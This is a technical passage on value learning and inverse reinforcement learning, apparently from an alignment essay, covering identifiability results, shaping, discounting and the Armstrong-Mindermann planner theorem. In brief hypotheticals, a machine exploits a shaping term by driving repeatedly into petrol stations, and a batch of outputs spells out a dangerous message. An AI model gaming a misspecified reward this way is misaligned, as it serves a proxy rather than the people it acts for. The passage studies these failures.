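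Generation in the limit offers no protection of this kind. But Taylor's guarantee requires knowing how often people do things, as well as which things they do, and she assumes unlimited computing power to learn b. The guarantee also limits harm only relative to ordinary human behaviour. Eight times the usual harm might be tolerable if the drivers being imitated are careful, but not if they are drunk.

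Taylor raises several objections herself. One is that the machine may be able to make only near-copies, and another concerns remote consequences. Making an ordinary burrito could change the course of history for the worse, so its expected harm may be huge, even if it is equally likely to change history for the better. The bound multiplies that harm and leaves out the benefits. A machine that could foresee these consequences could choose only from the worse half of the burritos, and doing so would take just one bit of unnaturalness.

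Another problem is that unnaturalness can accumulate when the machine repeats a task. If it makes 100 burritos independently, each with one bit of unnaturalness, the whole batch can have 100 bits. If the harms simply add up, the expected total is still at most twice that of 100 ordinary burritos. But if the harm comes from the combination, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ times the ordinary level, which is too high to offer any protection. In Taylor's example, each burrito looks harmless, but the batch together spells out a dangerous message.

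### Which aims tolerate caution

Caution does little harm when many different acts would serve equally well. A passenger who wants to get home doesn't mind if the car can identify only a few of the safe routes. The same is true of cooking dinner, tidying a room and much office work, at least in ordinary circumstances. For these tasks, people may want only a narrow range of reliably acceptable acts from the machine.

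Not knowing the rule is a bigger problem when the situation dictates the choice. In the running example, the learner avoids the exception by moving on to higher-numbered acts, but a driver who sees a child in the road can't switch to a different situation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to a learner that must complete a prompt, or opening string, chosen by the adversary, which is a reasonable stand-in for a situation the machine did not choose. Their guarantee covers prompts that every candidate language can complete in infinitely many ways. An emergency may leave only one acceptable option, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

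Some aims also need breadth. A medical system that gives excellent advice about common illnesses and none about rare ones produces only valid outputs, but it fails patients with rare illnesses. Other aims require acts that nobody has tried, such as making a new medicine. Such an act has a probability close to zero under ordinary practice, so it is extremely unnatural under Taylor's measure, whether the product is a cure or a poison.

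Ambitious value learning mostly concerns aims of this last sort. To pursue them, a machine would need a way to judge unfamiliar acts by what people are trying to achieve, and a list of acts they have approved doesn't provide one.

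## What demonstrations reveal about rewards and what they leave open

A reward function would let a machine evaluate acts that nobody has performed. To learn one, the machine needs evidence about how acts compare. Demonstrations, unlike approvals, provide some of that evidence.

If a driving instructor is driving as well as possible and turns left where she could have turned right, then turning right would have been no better. Her demonstration is therefore evidence about an action she didn't take, a kind of evidence that Gold's positive examples never provide.

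Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options. If C is the set of options and c* is the one the person chose, a perfect chooser's reward function satisfies

R(c*) ≥ R(c) for every option c in C.

In a demonstration, C contains every course of action the person could have taken, so one demonstration can yield many inequalities. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a rug. A person shows it a path that goes round the rug and reaches the goal. From this one path, the robot can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, getting it dirty or missing the goal, because the person could have taken paths that did those things but didn't.

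Sometimes the learner doesn't need to see the demonstration. Jeon and colleagues describe earlier work on a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been avoiding it, so the robot should too.

All of this depends on knowing what options the demonstrator was choosing from. Suppose the instructor always drives through the town centre because she has never heard of the new bypass. A learner that includes the bypass among her options will conclude that she dislikes it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner has to guess the set of options in a demonstration, and that a wrong guess can worsen its conclusions about the reward.

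### Finding what is forbidden from safe journeys

Under the right assumptions, demonstrations can reveal prohibitions even if nobody ever breaks one. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) considers a robot that has to work out which regions are unsafe by watching safe journeys. The robot is told how the vehicle can move and what the demonstrator is trying to minimize, such as distance or effort. It is also told that she takes the best safe path by that measure, or close to it. Any path to the same destination that is better by that measure must then be unsafe, or she would have taken it.

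The robot divides the map into cells. Every cell on a demonstrated path is safe, and every more efficient path that the demonstrator passed up contains at least one unsafe cell. A computer then searches for a way to mark cells as safe or unsafe that satisfies all these conditions. Suppose the demonstrator avoids a short cut through cells 1, 2 and 3. If she crosses cells 1 and 3 on other journeys, cell 2 must be unsafe. If she crosses only cell 1 on other journeys, cell 2, cell 3 or both could be unsafe. Chou and colleagues show that their method can identify a region that is certainly unsafe, though it may not find the whole unsafe region.

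The demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect. If the robot knows that her paths are at most 10 per cent longer than the shortest safe one, and she drives 11 kilometres, it can still conclude that any path shorter than 10 kilometres is unsafe.

The same reasoning would remove Gold's obstacle from the running example, in which people permit either every act or every act except one. Suppose the learner knows how easy each act is for the driver in each situation, and that for every number n, the record includes a situation in which act n is the easiest. If the driver does act n there, people permit it, and if she does something else, they forbid it, so her choices are in effect labelled examples. The learner can guess E until it sees the driver pass up the easiest act, and then guess that this act is the exception. It succeeds whichever rule is true.

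However, this works only because the costs are already known. Chou and colleagues need this assumption because a learner that treats a prohibition as just another cost often can't distinguish a driver who took a detour to avoid something forbidden from one who preferred that road. Ambitious value learning can't assume that the costs are known, since they are a large part of what it is supposed to learn.

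### What a perfect driver reveals

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found the exact condition a reward function must meet to fit a perfect agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates this condition for a world with finitely many states, where the agent receives a reward R(s) on arriving in state s. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward that comes t steps later counts γᵗ times as much.

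Let P be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy, and let Pₐ be the corresponding table when it takes action a instead. The policy is optimal if and only if

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality holds separately for each state. The expression (I − γP)⁻¹R is a list with one value for each state, namely the total discounted reward that the agent collects from there if it keeps to its policy. Multiplying the list by P gives the expected value of wherever the policy leads next, and multiplying it by Pₐ does the same for action a. So the condition requires that in no state would a single departure from the policy lead somewhere better.

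For example, suppose a driver is either in town or at the coast, and each day she can stay where she is or drive to the other place. She always goes to the coast and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(coast) ≥ R(town). However long the learner watches her, it learns only this inequality, so it can't tell whether she loves the coast or only slightly prefers it to town.

She might also not care where she is. A reward function that gives every state the same score makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. Ng and Russell's condition can't exclude it, because the left-hand side is zero when every entry in R is the same.

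### How mistakes reveal the strength of a preference

Oddly, a driver who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. Jeon and colleagues, like many researchers, use a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′)),

where the sum covers every option c′ in the set. The number β, which researchers call the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

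If a driver has two roads to choose from and β = 1, taking one road 73 per cent of the time means she values it one unit more than the other, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73. A split of 88 to 12 means a difference of about two units, and 95 to 5 about three. In general, the difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies, divided by β. A perfect driver would take the better road every time in all three cases, so her choices would show which road she prefers but not by how much.

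Under this model, a driver whose reward function gives everything the same score would choose each option equally often. The learner can therefore also rule out that reward function as soon as it is sure that the driver it observes doesn't choose this way.

The learner needs to know β, since a reward difference of one unit at β = 1 produces the same 73 to 27 split as half a unit at β = 2. The formula is also an assumption. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the description that assumes the least about a person whose choices are nearly the best on average, which makes it a sensible default but doesn't show that people behave this way. A driver might take the second road 27 per cent of the time because she likes variety, and the learner would misread this as evidence of how strongly she prefers the first. We can assume for now that the learner knows how the driver turns her values into choices,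 since not knowing this is a separate problem.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Even with that knowledge and unlimited data, the learner may be unable to tell some reward functions apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) aims to describe exactly which ones.

A source of data can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the data that somebody with that reward function would produce. For demonstrations, f(R) is the person's policy, which the learner would know completely after watching forever. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the division of all reward functions into these groups is the *invariance partition* of f. If the true reward function is R*, the learner sees only f(R*), so at best it can identify the group that contains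 R*, but not which member of the group is R*.

For a perfect agent, the groups are very large. Skalse and colleagues assume that when several actions are tied for best, the agent sometimes takes each of them, so its policy reveals all the best actions in every state. They prove that the reward functions that fit are exactly those that can be built as follows. Each state s is assigned any number Ψ(s). The rewards are then chosen so that, for each of the best actions, the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, this total falls short of Ψ(s), by any amount.

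Far fewer reward functions fit the behaviour of a noisily rational agent who follows the formula above but judges each action by the total reward it can lead to. How often she chooses each action shows how much more she values some actions than others. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the reward function, alone or together, leave her behaviour exactly as it was: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action.

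Watching a driver's journeys may not reveal her full policy. A perfect driver never ends up in the ditch, so she never shows what she would do there. A noisy driver eventually takes every available action, and so visits every state she can reach.

#### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described potential shaping in 1999. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′.

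Suppose the potential is 10 at a petrol station and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. The change adds 9 to the reward for driving into the station and subtracts 10 from the reward for driving out. It also subtracts 1 for each step the driver stays there, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If she leaves one step after arriving, discounting reduces the loss of 10 to 9, which cancels the gain. If she stays one step longer, the sum is 9 − 0.9 − 8.1, which is also zero. If she never leaves, the discounted losses from staying add up to 9, so the total is again zero. A driver who starts at the station loses 10 whatever she does.

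The change therefore never gives her a reason to drive differently, whether she drives perfectly or makes random errors. But anyone who read the new reward function as a description of her values would think she loves arriving at petrol stations and hates leaving them.

#### Moving reward between outcomes

Suppose a driver can take a mountain road or a valley road. The mountain road is equally likely to be clear or icy, and she can't find out which until she is on it. The valley road is worth 0 to her. One possible reward function gives the mountain road 1 whether clear or icy. Another gives it 10 if clear and −8 if icy.

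The average is 1 in both cases, so both reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A perfect driver always takes the mountain road, and a noisy driver with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time. We can't tell whether ice bothers her, however many journeys we observe at these odds.

In winter, the mountain road is icy three times out of four. For the driver who doesn't mind ice, the road is still worth 1. For the other driver, it is worth 10/4 − 3 × 8/4 = −3.5, so she never takes it if she chooses perfectly, and takes it only about 3 per cent of the time if her choices are noisy. A machine that learned the wrong one of these reward functions from summer data would have fitted that data perfectly, but could take her on the icy road in winter.

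The two reward functions belong to an infinite family. If the driver gets 1 + k on a clear road and 1 − k on an icy one, the average at even odds is 1 for every value of k. At the winter odds, the average is 1 − k/2, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the odds of an action's outcomes change, then for any expected reward you choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward under the new odds. The theorem shows only that bad candidates exist. Whether a learner chooses one depends on how its designers built it to choose among hypotheses that fit equally well.

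Scoring only actions and ignoring outcomes would not show what the driver wants in winter. Taking the mountain road would unambiguously have a score of 1, but that score has the summer odds built into it.

#### When the ambiguity matters

If the machine will only drive on the same roads at the same odds, the ambiguity does no harm. Every reward function in the group makes the same policy optimal, so the machine can pick any of them. It can even outdo the driver, who takes the mountain road 73 per cent of the time, by taking it every time.

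Skalse and colleagues express this by letting g stand for whatever the designers want to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same g. Demonstrations from a noisy driver are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where she drove, but they can be insufficient for finding the best policy in a different environment.

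This is awkward for value learning, because one reason to infer a driver's goals instead of copying her was to let a machine pursue them on roads she had never driven. The guarantee covers improving on her driving on the roads she already drives, but it may not hold on new ones.

### Learning from more than one environment

Watching the driver in winter as well as in summer would show how she values an icy road. Let x be the value of a clear mountain road and y the value of an icy one. Her summer choices show that x/2 + y/2 = 1. Suppose her winter choices show that x/4 + 3y/4 = −3.5. Each equation alone has infinitely many solutions, but only x = 10 and y = −8 satisfy both.

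Amin and Singh call an ambiguity *experimental* if two reward functions fit the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, so observing more environments can remove it. They call an ambiguity *representational* if it remains whatever the environment. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting a constant from every reward or changing the units never affects what a perfect agent does. They also count the ambiguity created by a reward function that gives everything the same score as representational, since that function fits any behaviour in any environment.

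Potential shaping belongs with the representational kind if rewards can depend on transitions between states. It doesn't change anyone's decisions in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. So watching the driver on different roads wouldn't reveal whether their reward includes a shaping term for petrol stations, but this wouldn't matter, because the term wouldn't affect their decisions on any road.

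Amin and Singh illustrate the experimental kind with a maze agent that always takes the shortest path to a square, x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, which lies on one of its shortest paths. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may have to choose between the two squares. In their example, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows that it values y and gives some idea of how much.

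They then show that an experimenter who can choose any environment can quickly learn everything about the rewards except the representational part, to any desired accuracy. She first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose where to stay within each pair. Each such experiment eliminates half the candidates for the best state, so she soon finds it, and a similar procedure finds the worst. For each remaining state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, she finds where that state lies on a scale from worst to best. She can do this for all the states at once. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, she needs about 30 experiments in total.

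Nobody could run these experiments on a person, because they would involve offering her a choice between staying in a traffic jam forever and a gamble between the best and worst situations of her life. Amin and Singh agree that such control is unrealistic, and they also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In their simulations, one square in a grid of 100 was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best attempt misjudged some square by more than 5. An experimenter who can choose further mazes can keep shrinking the set of reward functions that fit the observed behavior, and Amin and Singh prove that always picking the maze that is expected to shrink the set most is close to the best strategy.

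#### How two environments can be enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a stronger conclusion for noisily rational agents. They assign rewards to pairs of states and actions, so an icy road would count as a separate state.

Cao and colleagues first show how much of the reward function remains undetermined when an agent is observed in a single environment. If there are 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The agent's policy gives 4 frequencies for each state, but these must add up to 1, so the policy contains only 300 independent numbers. The remaining 100 are free, one for each state. They prove that whatever value you assign to being in each state, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed policy.

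It is hard to tell from a demonstration whether an action is attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to. A driver who often takes the road past the lake may enjoy the lake or want to reach the village beyond it. The learner can lower the lake's reward by any amount and still explain her choice by raising the village's reward to compensate.

Observing the driver in a second environment can help distinguish these explanations. If a landslide cuts off the village and she still goes to the lake, she probably enjoys the lake. A change in her patience would also help, since she gives less weight to the village when she cares less about the future. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward function but different environments or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. The two cases must differ enough that any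 other change to the rewards would alter at least one of the policies. With 100 states and 4 actions, this condition involves 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so it should usually hold if the actions' effects vary enough.

A deadline can have the same effect. As a trip nears its end, fewer future rewards remain, so the driver's choices depend more on immediate ones. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can then be enough if the rewards don't change over time, the learner knows what the final state is worth, and the driver can reach a wide enough range of states in the time available.

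These theorems assume that the learner knows the policies, each environment's transition probabilities, the discount factors and the amount of noise exactly. Real estimates contain errors, and if the two environments are nearly the same, small ones can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. The assumption that both agents share one reward function is also doubtful for people. A driver who takes fewer risks after having a child may want different things now. If so, a learner that treats her driving before and after as evidence about one set of values will infer the wrong values. Sometimes the learner can detect this because no single reward function fits both records.

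#### When the machine plans differently from the person

Even if the roads stay the same, the machine can go wrong if it discounts the future at a different rate from the person it watched. At a discount factor of 0.9, the petrol station rewards cancel out. At 0.8, a quick visit yields 9 − 8 = 1, so the machine could keep collecting reward by driving in and out of petrol stations all day. At 0.99, the same visit yields −0.9, so the machine would avoid petrol stations unless it badly needed fuel.

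*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that this problem is hard to avoid with people. Most theories of IRL assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, for some positive k. This gives the near future extra weight and can make people change their minds.

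In their example, k is 1. Joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Before joining, a person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Exercising is then immediate and the benefits are one step away, so she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and goes home. A person who foresaw this wouldn't join, but one who could commit herself to the original plan would join and exercise.

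Skalse and Abate model a noisy version of each of these people. They prove that unlimited demonstrations can leave the reward function too ambiguous for a machine that discounts exponentially, even if the learner is given the kind of person and exactly how she discounts. In nearly every environment where each episode must end, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same human behaviour but a different optimal policy for the machine. The only exception is when the machine's discount factor matches the person's discounting over the first step, and even then the ambiguity remains in some environments.

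Designers could make the machine discount future rewards as the person does, but then it would let her skip the gym as readily as she lets herself. If they regard her impatience as a weakness and want the machine to plan without it, her behaviour doesn't determine what the machine should do.

### Acting when several rewards fit

A machine that can't identify the reward function still has to choose an action. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli propose considering every reward function that fits and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss, where the loss under each reward function is how much worse the action is than the best one available.

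Suppose the machine has watched the driver only in summer and now has to choose a road for her in winter. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only the two original reward functions are possible. If it takes the mountain road and she hates ice, it loses 3.5 compared with the valley road. If it takes the valley road and she doesn't mind ice, it loses 1. It should therefore take the valley road. It could do slightly better by choosing at random, taking the mountain road with probability 2/9, because the expected loss is then 7/9 under both reward functions.

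Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for a given purpose. Their measure is a number, whereas Skalse and colleagues give only a yes or no. If the machine's purpose is to do exactly as well as the driver did in summer, the same data have an uninformativeness of zero, because the machine can copy her.

The worst-case loss can also be too large to accept. If every reward function in the family 1 + k and 1 − k is possible, with no limit on k, the driver might love or hate ice to any degree, and both roads have an unlimited worst-case loss in winter. Lazzati and Metelli recognise that some problems have no robust solution. The designers must then collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. A limit on the size of rewards would make the worst case finite, but somebody would have to justify it.

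The method also doesn't weight reward functions by how plausible they are. If nine drivers in ten didn't mind ice, the mountain road would have an expected loss of 0.35 and the valley road 0.9, so the valley road, though the cautious choice, would be worse on average. Lazzati and Metelli consider only the worst case because their learner has no such probabilities. The guarantee also holds only if the true reward function is among the learner's candidates, which it may not be if the learner's model of how the driver chooses is wrong.

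### Unlearnable and unidentifiable

These ambiguities differ from Gold's obstacle, although in both cases a learner can watch forever without finding the right answer. In Gold's setting, different hypotheses always produce different complete data. The learner fails because it has to guess from a finite part of that data, and no single way of guessing works for every hypothesis in the class.

The two mountain-road reward functions produce the same data at even odds, so a learner that saw the whole infinite record at once still couldn't tell them apart, however it made its guesses. The reward functions are *unidentifiable* from that record.

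The two failures also have different remedies. Cutting the hypothesis class down to a finite one always removes Gold's obstacle, but unidentifiability can remain even with only two reward functions. Unless the designer rules out one of them, the learner needs a different kind of evidence to tell them apart, such as the driver's choices in winter rather than more summer journeys.

Gold's obstacle doesn't arise in the settings that Skalse and colleagues study, because these have finitely many states and actions. A perfect driver can have only finitely many different sets of best actions, so a learner that sees her use all of her best actions eventually settles on the right sets. For a noisy driver, the learner can track the proportion of times she takes each action in each state. As Cao and colleagues point out, these proportions converge to the true probabilities if every state keeps recurring,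 so the learner can approximate her policy arbitrarily closely. It can therefore find the right group of reward functions, at least approximately, but it can't identify the right function within that group.

With infinitely many situations, however, Gold's obstacle can return. Suppose a perfect driver can either brake or swerve in each situation. Either the two are equally good everywhere, or there is one situation in which swerving is worse. Each situation keeps recurring, and where both actions are equally good, she eventually does both. A learner gains nothing from seeing her brake, because she brakes in every situation. If she swerves in a situation, the learner knows that swerving is acceptable there, but if she hasn't swerved yet, the learner can't tell whether swerving is worse or she just hasn't done it yet. This is the running example with "swerve in situation n" in place of act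 n, and the same proof shows that no learner can succeed in every case.

The inequality from a perfect choice is too weak to prevent this, since it shows only that the rejected option was no better, not whether it was worse. Knowing how the driver breaks ties would help. If she tosses a fair coin whenever both actions are equally good, she would be very unlikely to brake 30 times in a row in the same situation unless swerving was worse there. A learner that required longer runs for later situations on its list would, with probability 1, make only finitely many wrong guesses.

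## Separating values from mistakes in planning

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the driver turns her values into choices, whether perfectly or with a known amount of noise. Nobody knows this about real people. A driver who misses her exit may have been distracted, or she may have wanted a longer drive. A learner that doesn't know how well she plans has to work out both her skill and her values from the same record of her choices.

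Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a record of someone's behavior isn't enough to separate her values from her mistakes in planning. In their model, a reward function R gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of a person's skill, biases and blind spots. A person with planner p and reward function R follows the policy π = p(R). Any planner and reward function that together produce π are *compatible* with her policy, and the learner has to pick the right pair.

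The learner has a complete and accurate description of how the environment works and of π, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

### Every reward function fits every policy

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives is one such p. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but the theorem implies that even knowing everything somebody does would not rule out any hypothesis about what she wants.

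Suppose a diner always picks cake over salad. She may like cake more and plan well. She may like salad more but plan so badly that she always picks the worse option. Or her planning may ignore what she likes, so that she would pick cake regardless. There are also more believable explanations, such as that she prefers salad but gives in when she sees the cake. All of these explanations predict the same choice at every meal, but a machine that orders for her should order cake if the first is true and salad if the second is.

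Watching the driver in more situations doesn't help separate her values from her planning mistakes. Her winter journeys revealed how she felt about ice only because the learner knew how she planned. Without that knowledge, winter journeys only add situations to the policy, and a single planner can produce both her summer and her winter driving, whatever the reward function.

A machine that acts on a guess can lose a great deal. Let V(π, R) be the expected total reward that a policy π earns under R, and let V*(R) be the most that any policy could earn. The *regret* of π under R is the difference:

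Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the machine can't rule this one out.

The half comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. Some reward function R′ allows the largest possible regret, M. Under R′, the machine's regret is how far its policy scores below the best policy. Under −R′, which reverses every score, the best and worst policies swap places, so the machine's regret is how far its policy scores above the worst policy under R′. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. If the diner's favourite dish is worth 1 and the other −1, M is 2. A machine that always serves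 cake has a regret of 0 if she prefers cake and 2 if she prefers salad. A machine that tosses a coin to choose the dish has an expected regret of 1 either way, and no policy has a better worst case.

Using probabilities instead of worst cases only moves the problem. The probability of the observed policy, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum covers every planner p. The learner therefore needs a probability P(p) for each planner before it can start, and behaviour can't supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

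### Why simplicity may not help

A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets round theorems like this one, so they seldom worry people who build learning systems. The paper's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, can't be relied on to reject a planner that always picks the worst option, even though such a planner seems contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a given programming language. A compatible pair can't be much simpler than the policy, because applying p to R gives π. So a compatible pair that is barely more complex than the policy is about as simple as possible. They give three such pairs, which they call degenerate. In the table, −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R).

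| Pair | How it produces the policy | What it implies about the diner |
|---|---|---|
| (p₀, 0) | p₀ returns π whatever the reward function, and every reward is 0 | She wants nothing |
| (p₁, R₁) | p₁ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R₁ gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included |
| (−p₁, −R₁) | −p₁ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R₁ gives −1 to whatever π does | She hates everything she does |

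A machine that adopted the second pair would help a driver miss her exit again, and one that adopted the third would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does.

To compare these pairs with all the others, Armstrong and Mindermann build them from six basic operations:

1. Add the zero reward function to a planner, turning p into (p, 0).
2. Add the greedy planner to a reward function, turning R into (p₁, R).
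3. Apply a planner to its reward function, turning (p, R) into p(R).
4. Reverse both parts of a pair, turning (p, R) into (−p, −R).
5. Turn a policy π into the planner p₀ that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy π into the reward function R₁ that rewards following it.

Given any compatible pair, operation 3 recovers π. From π, operations 5 and 1 produce (p₀, 0), and operations 6 and 2 produce (p₁, R₁). Operation 4 turns (p₁, R₁) into (−p₁, −R₁).

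Each operation should take only a few lines of code. The greedy planner, for example, needs a loop that goes through the actions and remembers the best one so far. But somebody could invent a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. The proof therefore has to restrict the language. A language is *c-reasonable* if neither operation 4 nor any of the three routes to a degenerate pair ever adds more than c to the complexity of the pair it starts from. If K is complexity in that language and F is any of these four transformations, then

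K(F(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R).

Each route turns the simplest pair compatible with π into a degenerate pair and adds at most c to its complexity, so all three degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum.

Reversing a sensible pair also gives a compatible pair, because the two minus signs cancel: −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing a pair adds at most c to its complexity, and reversing it twice gives back the original, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. A person's values and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple when each is paired with the planner that fits it.

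How much the word "about" helps a learner depends on c, and the proof gives no value for c. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, a gap of 20 bits makes one pair about a million times less likely than the other. The theorem allows a gap of that size in either direction. It also leaves open which languages count as reasonable, and researchers don't agree on the answer.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure also counts running time, (p₀, 0) still does well, since p₀ takes no longer to run than π. The other two degenerate pairs also do well if planners can read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, because each has one trivial part. A rule that both parts must be equally complex would exclude them, but somebody could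 satisfy the rule with a new pair that works like (p₀, 0) in some states and like (p₁, R₁) in the rest.

### Whether the sensible pair is complicated

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a sensible pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, is well above the minimum complexity. If they are right, a learner that preferred simple pairs would choose a degenerate pair over a sensible one. Their supporting arguments are mostly qualitative. They can't make them much more rigorous, because a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem.

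One argument is that a sensible pair has to include a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is in every case, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since they imply that a person makes either no mistakes or only mistakes.

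They also argue that this detail isn't in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people from the same culture disagree about which choices are rational. Even one person may change her mind after hearing an argument, or give different answers when survey questions are in a different order. Anyone who writes down a sensible pair has to choose between these judgements. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

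In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Occam's razor might be enough, because the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner applied to a reward function, the shortest program for π may consist of p, R and an instruction to apply p to R. A degenerate pair has to contain π, so its shortest program would contain the sensible pair and a few extra lines. A learner that tried programs in order of length would then reach the sensible pair first. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity but doesn't identify the simplest pair.

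Kokotajlo thinks the arguments for the conjecture miss this possibility. The detail about biases shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, since it comes from a huge and messy brain. A pair can also contain more information than the policy without being more complex. Every method of generating a policy contains information that the policy lacks, yet the policy's complexity is defined as the length of the shortest such method.

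Kokotajlo adds that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events E by laws L and initial conditions C such that L(C) = E. Somebody could propose degenerate laws that return E whatever the initial conditions, yet most people trust simplicity to find the right laws. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the original paper's authors, argues that the two cases differ. It doesn't matter which of two physical theories we use if they always make the same predictions, but it can matter enormously which of two sets of preferences a machine serves, even if both predict the same behaviour. Kokotajlo replies that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which degenerate laws would get wrong.

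Armstrong's main response was that a sensible pair of planner and reward function can be used to compute both the policy and a full account of the person's biases. The pair must therefore be more complex than the policy unless there is a simple way to derive that account from the policy, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the sensible pair, the account of biases adds almost no complexity.

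Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture is still open. But his hypothesis is a bold claim about people, and he suspects it is false. He expects the simplest account of human behaviour to have many components, and people to disagree about which ones a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on. Even if the hypothesis is true, a real learner would have to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, and a small error could lead it to a degenerate or reversed pair.

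### Normative assumptions

People separate values from mistakes all the time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Nobody concludes that he wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline, because we know people underestimate how long their work will take.

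The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about one another that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. Such assumptions concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce them from behaviour alone. The formula for the noisy driver was a strong normative assumption because it excluded every systematic bias. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that much weaker assumptions will be enough, but a few that only exclude particular degenerate pairs would be too weak. Armstrong estimates that two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but he expects others that are almost as bad to take their place.

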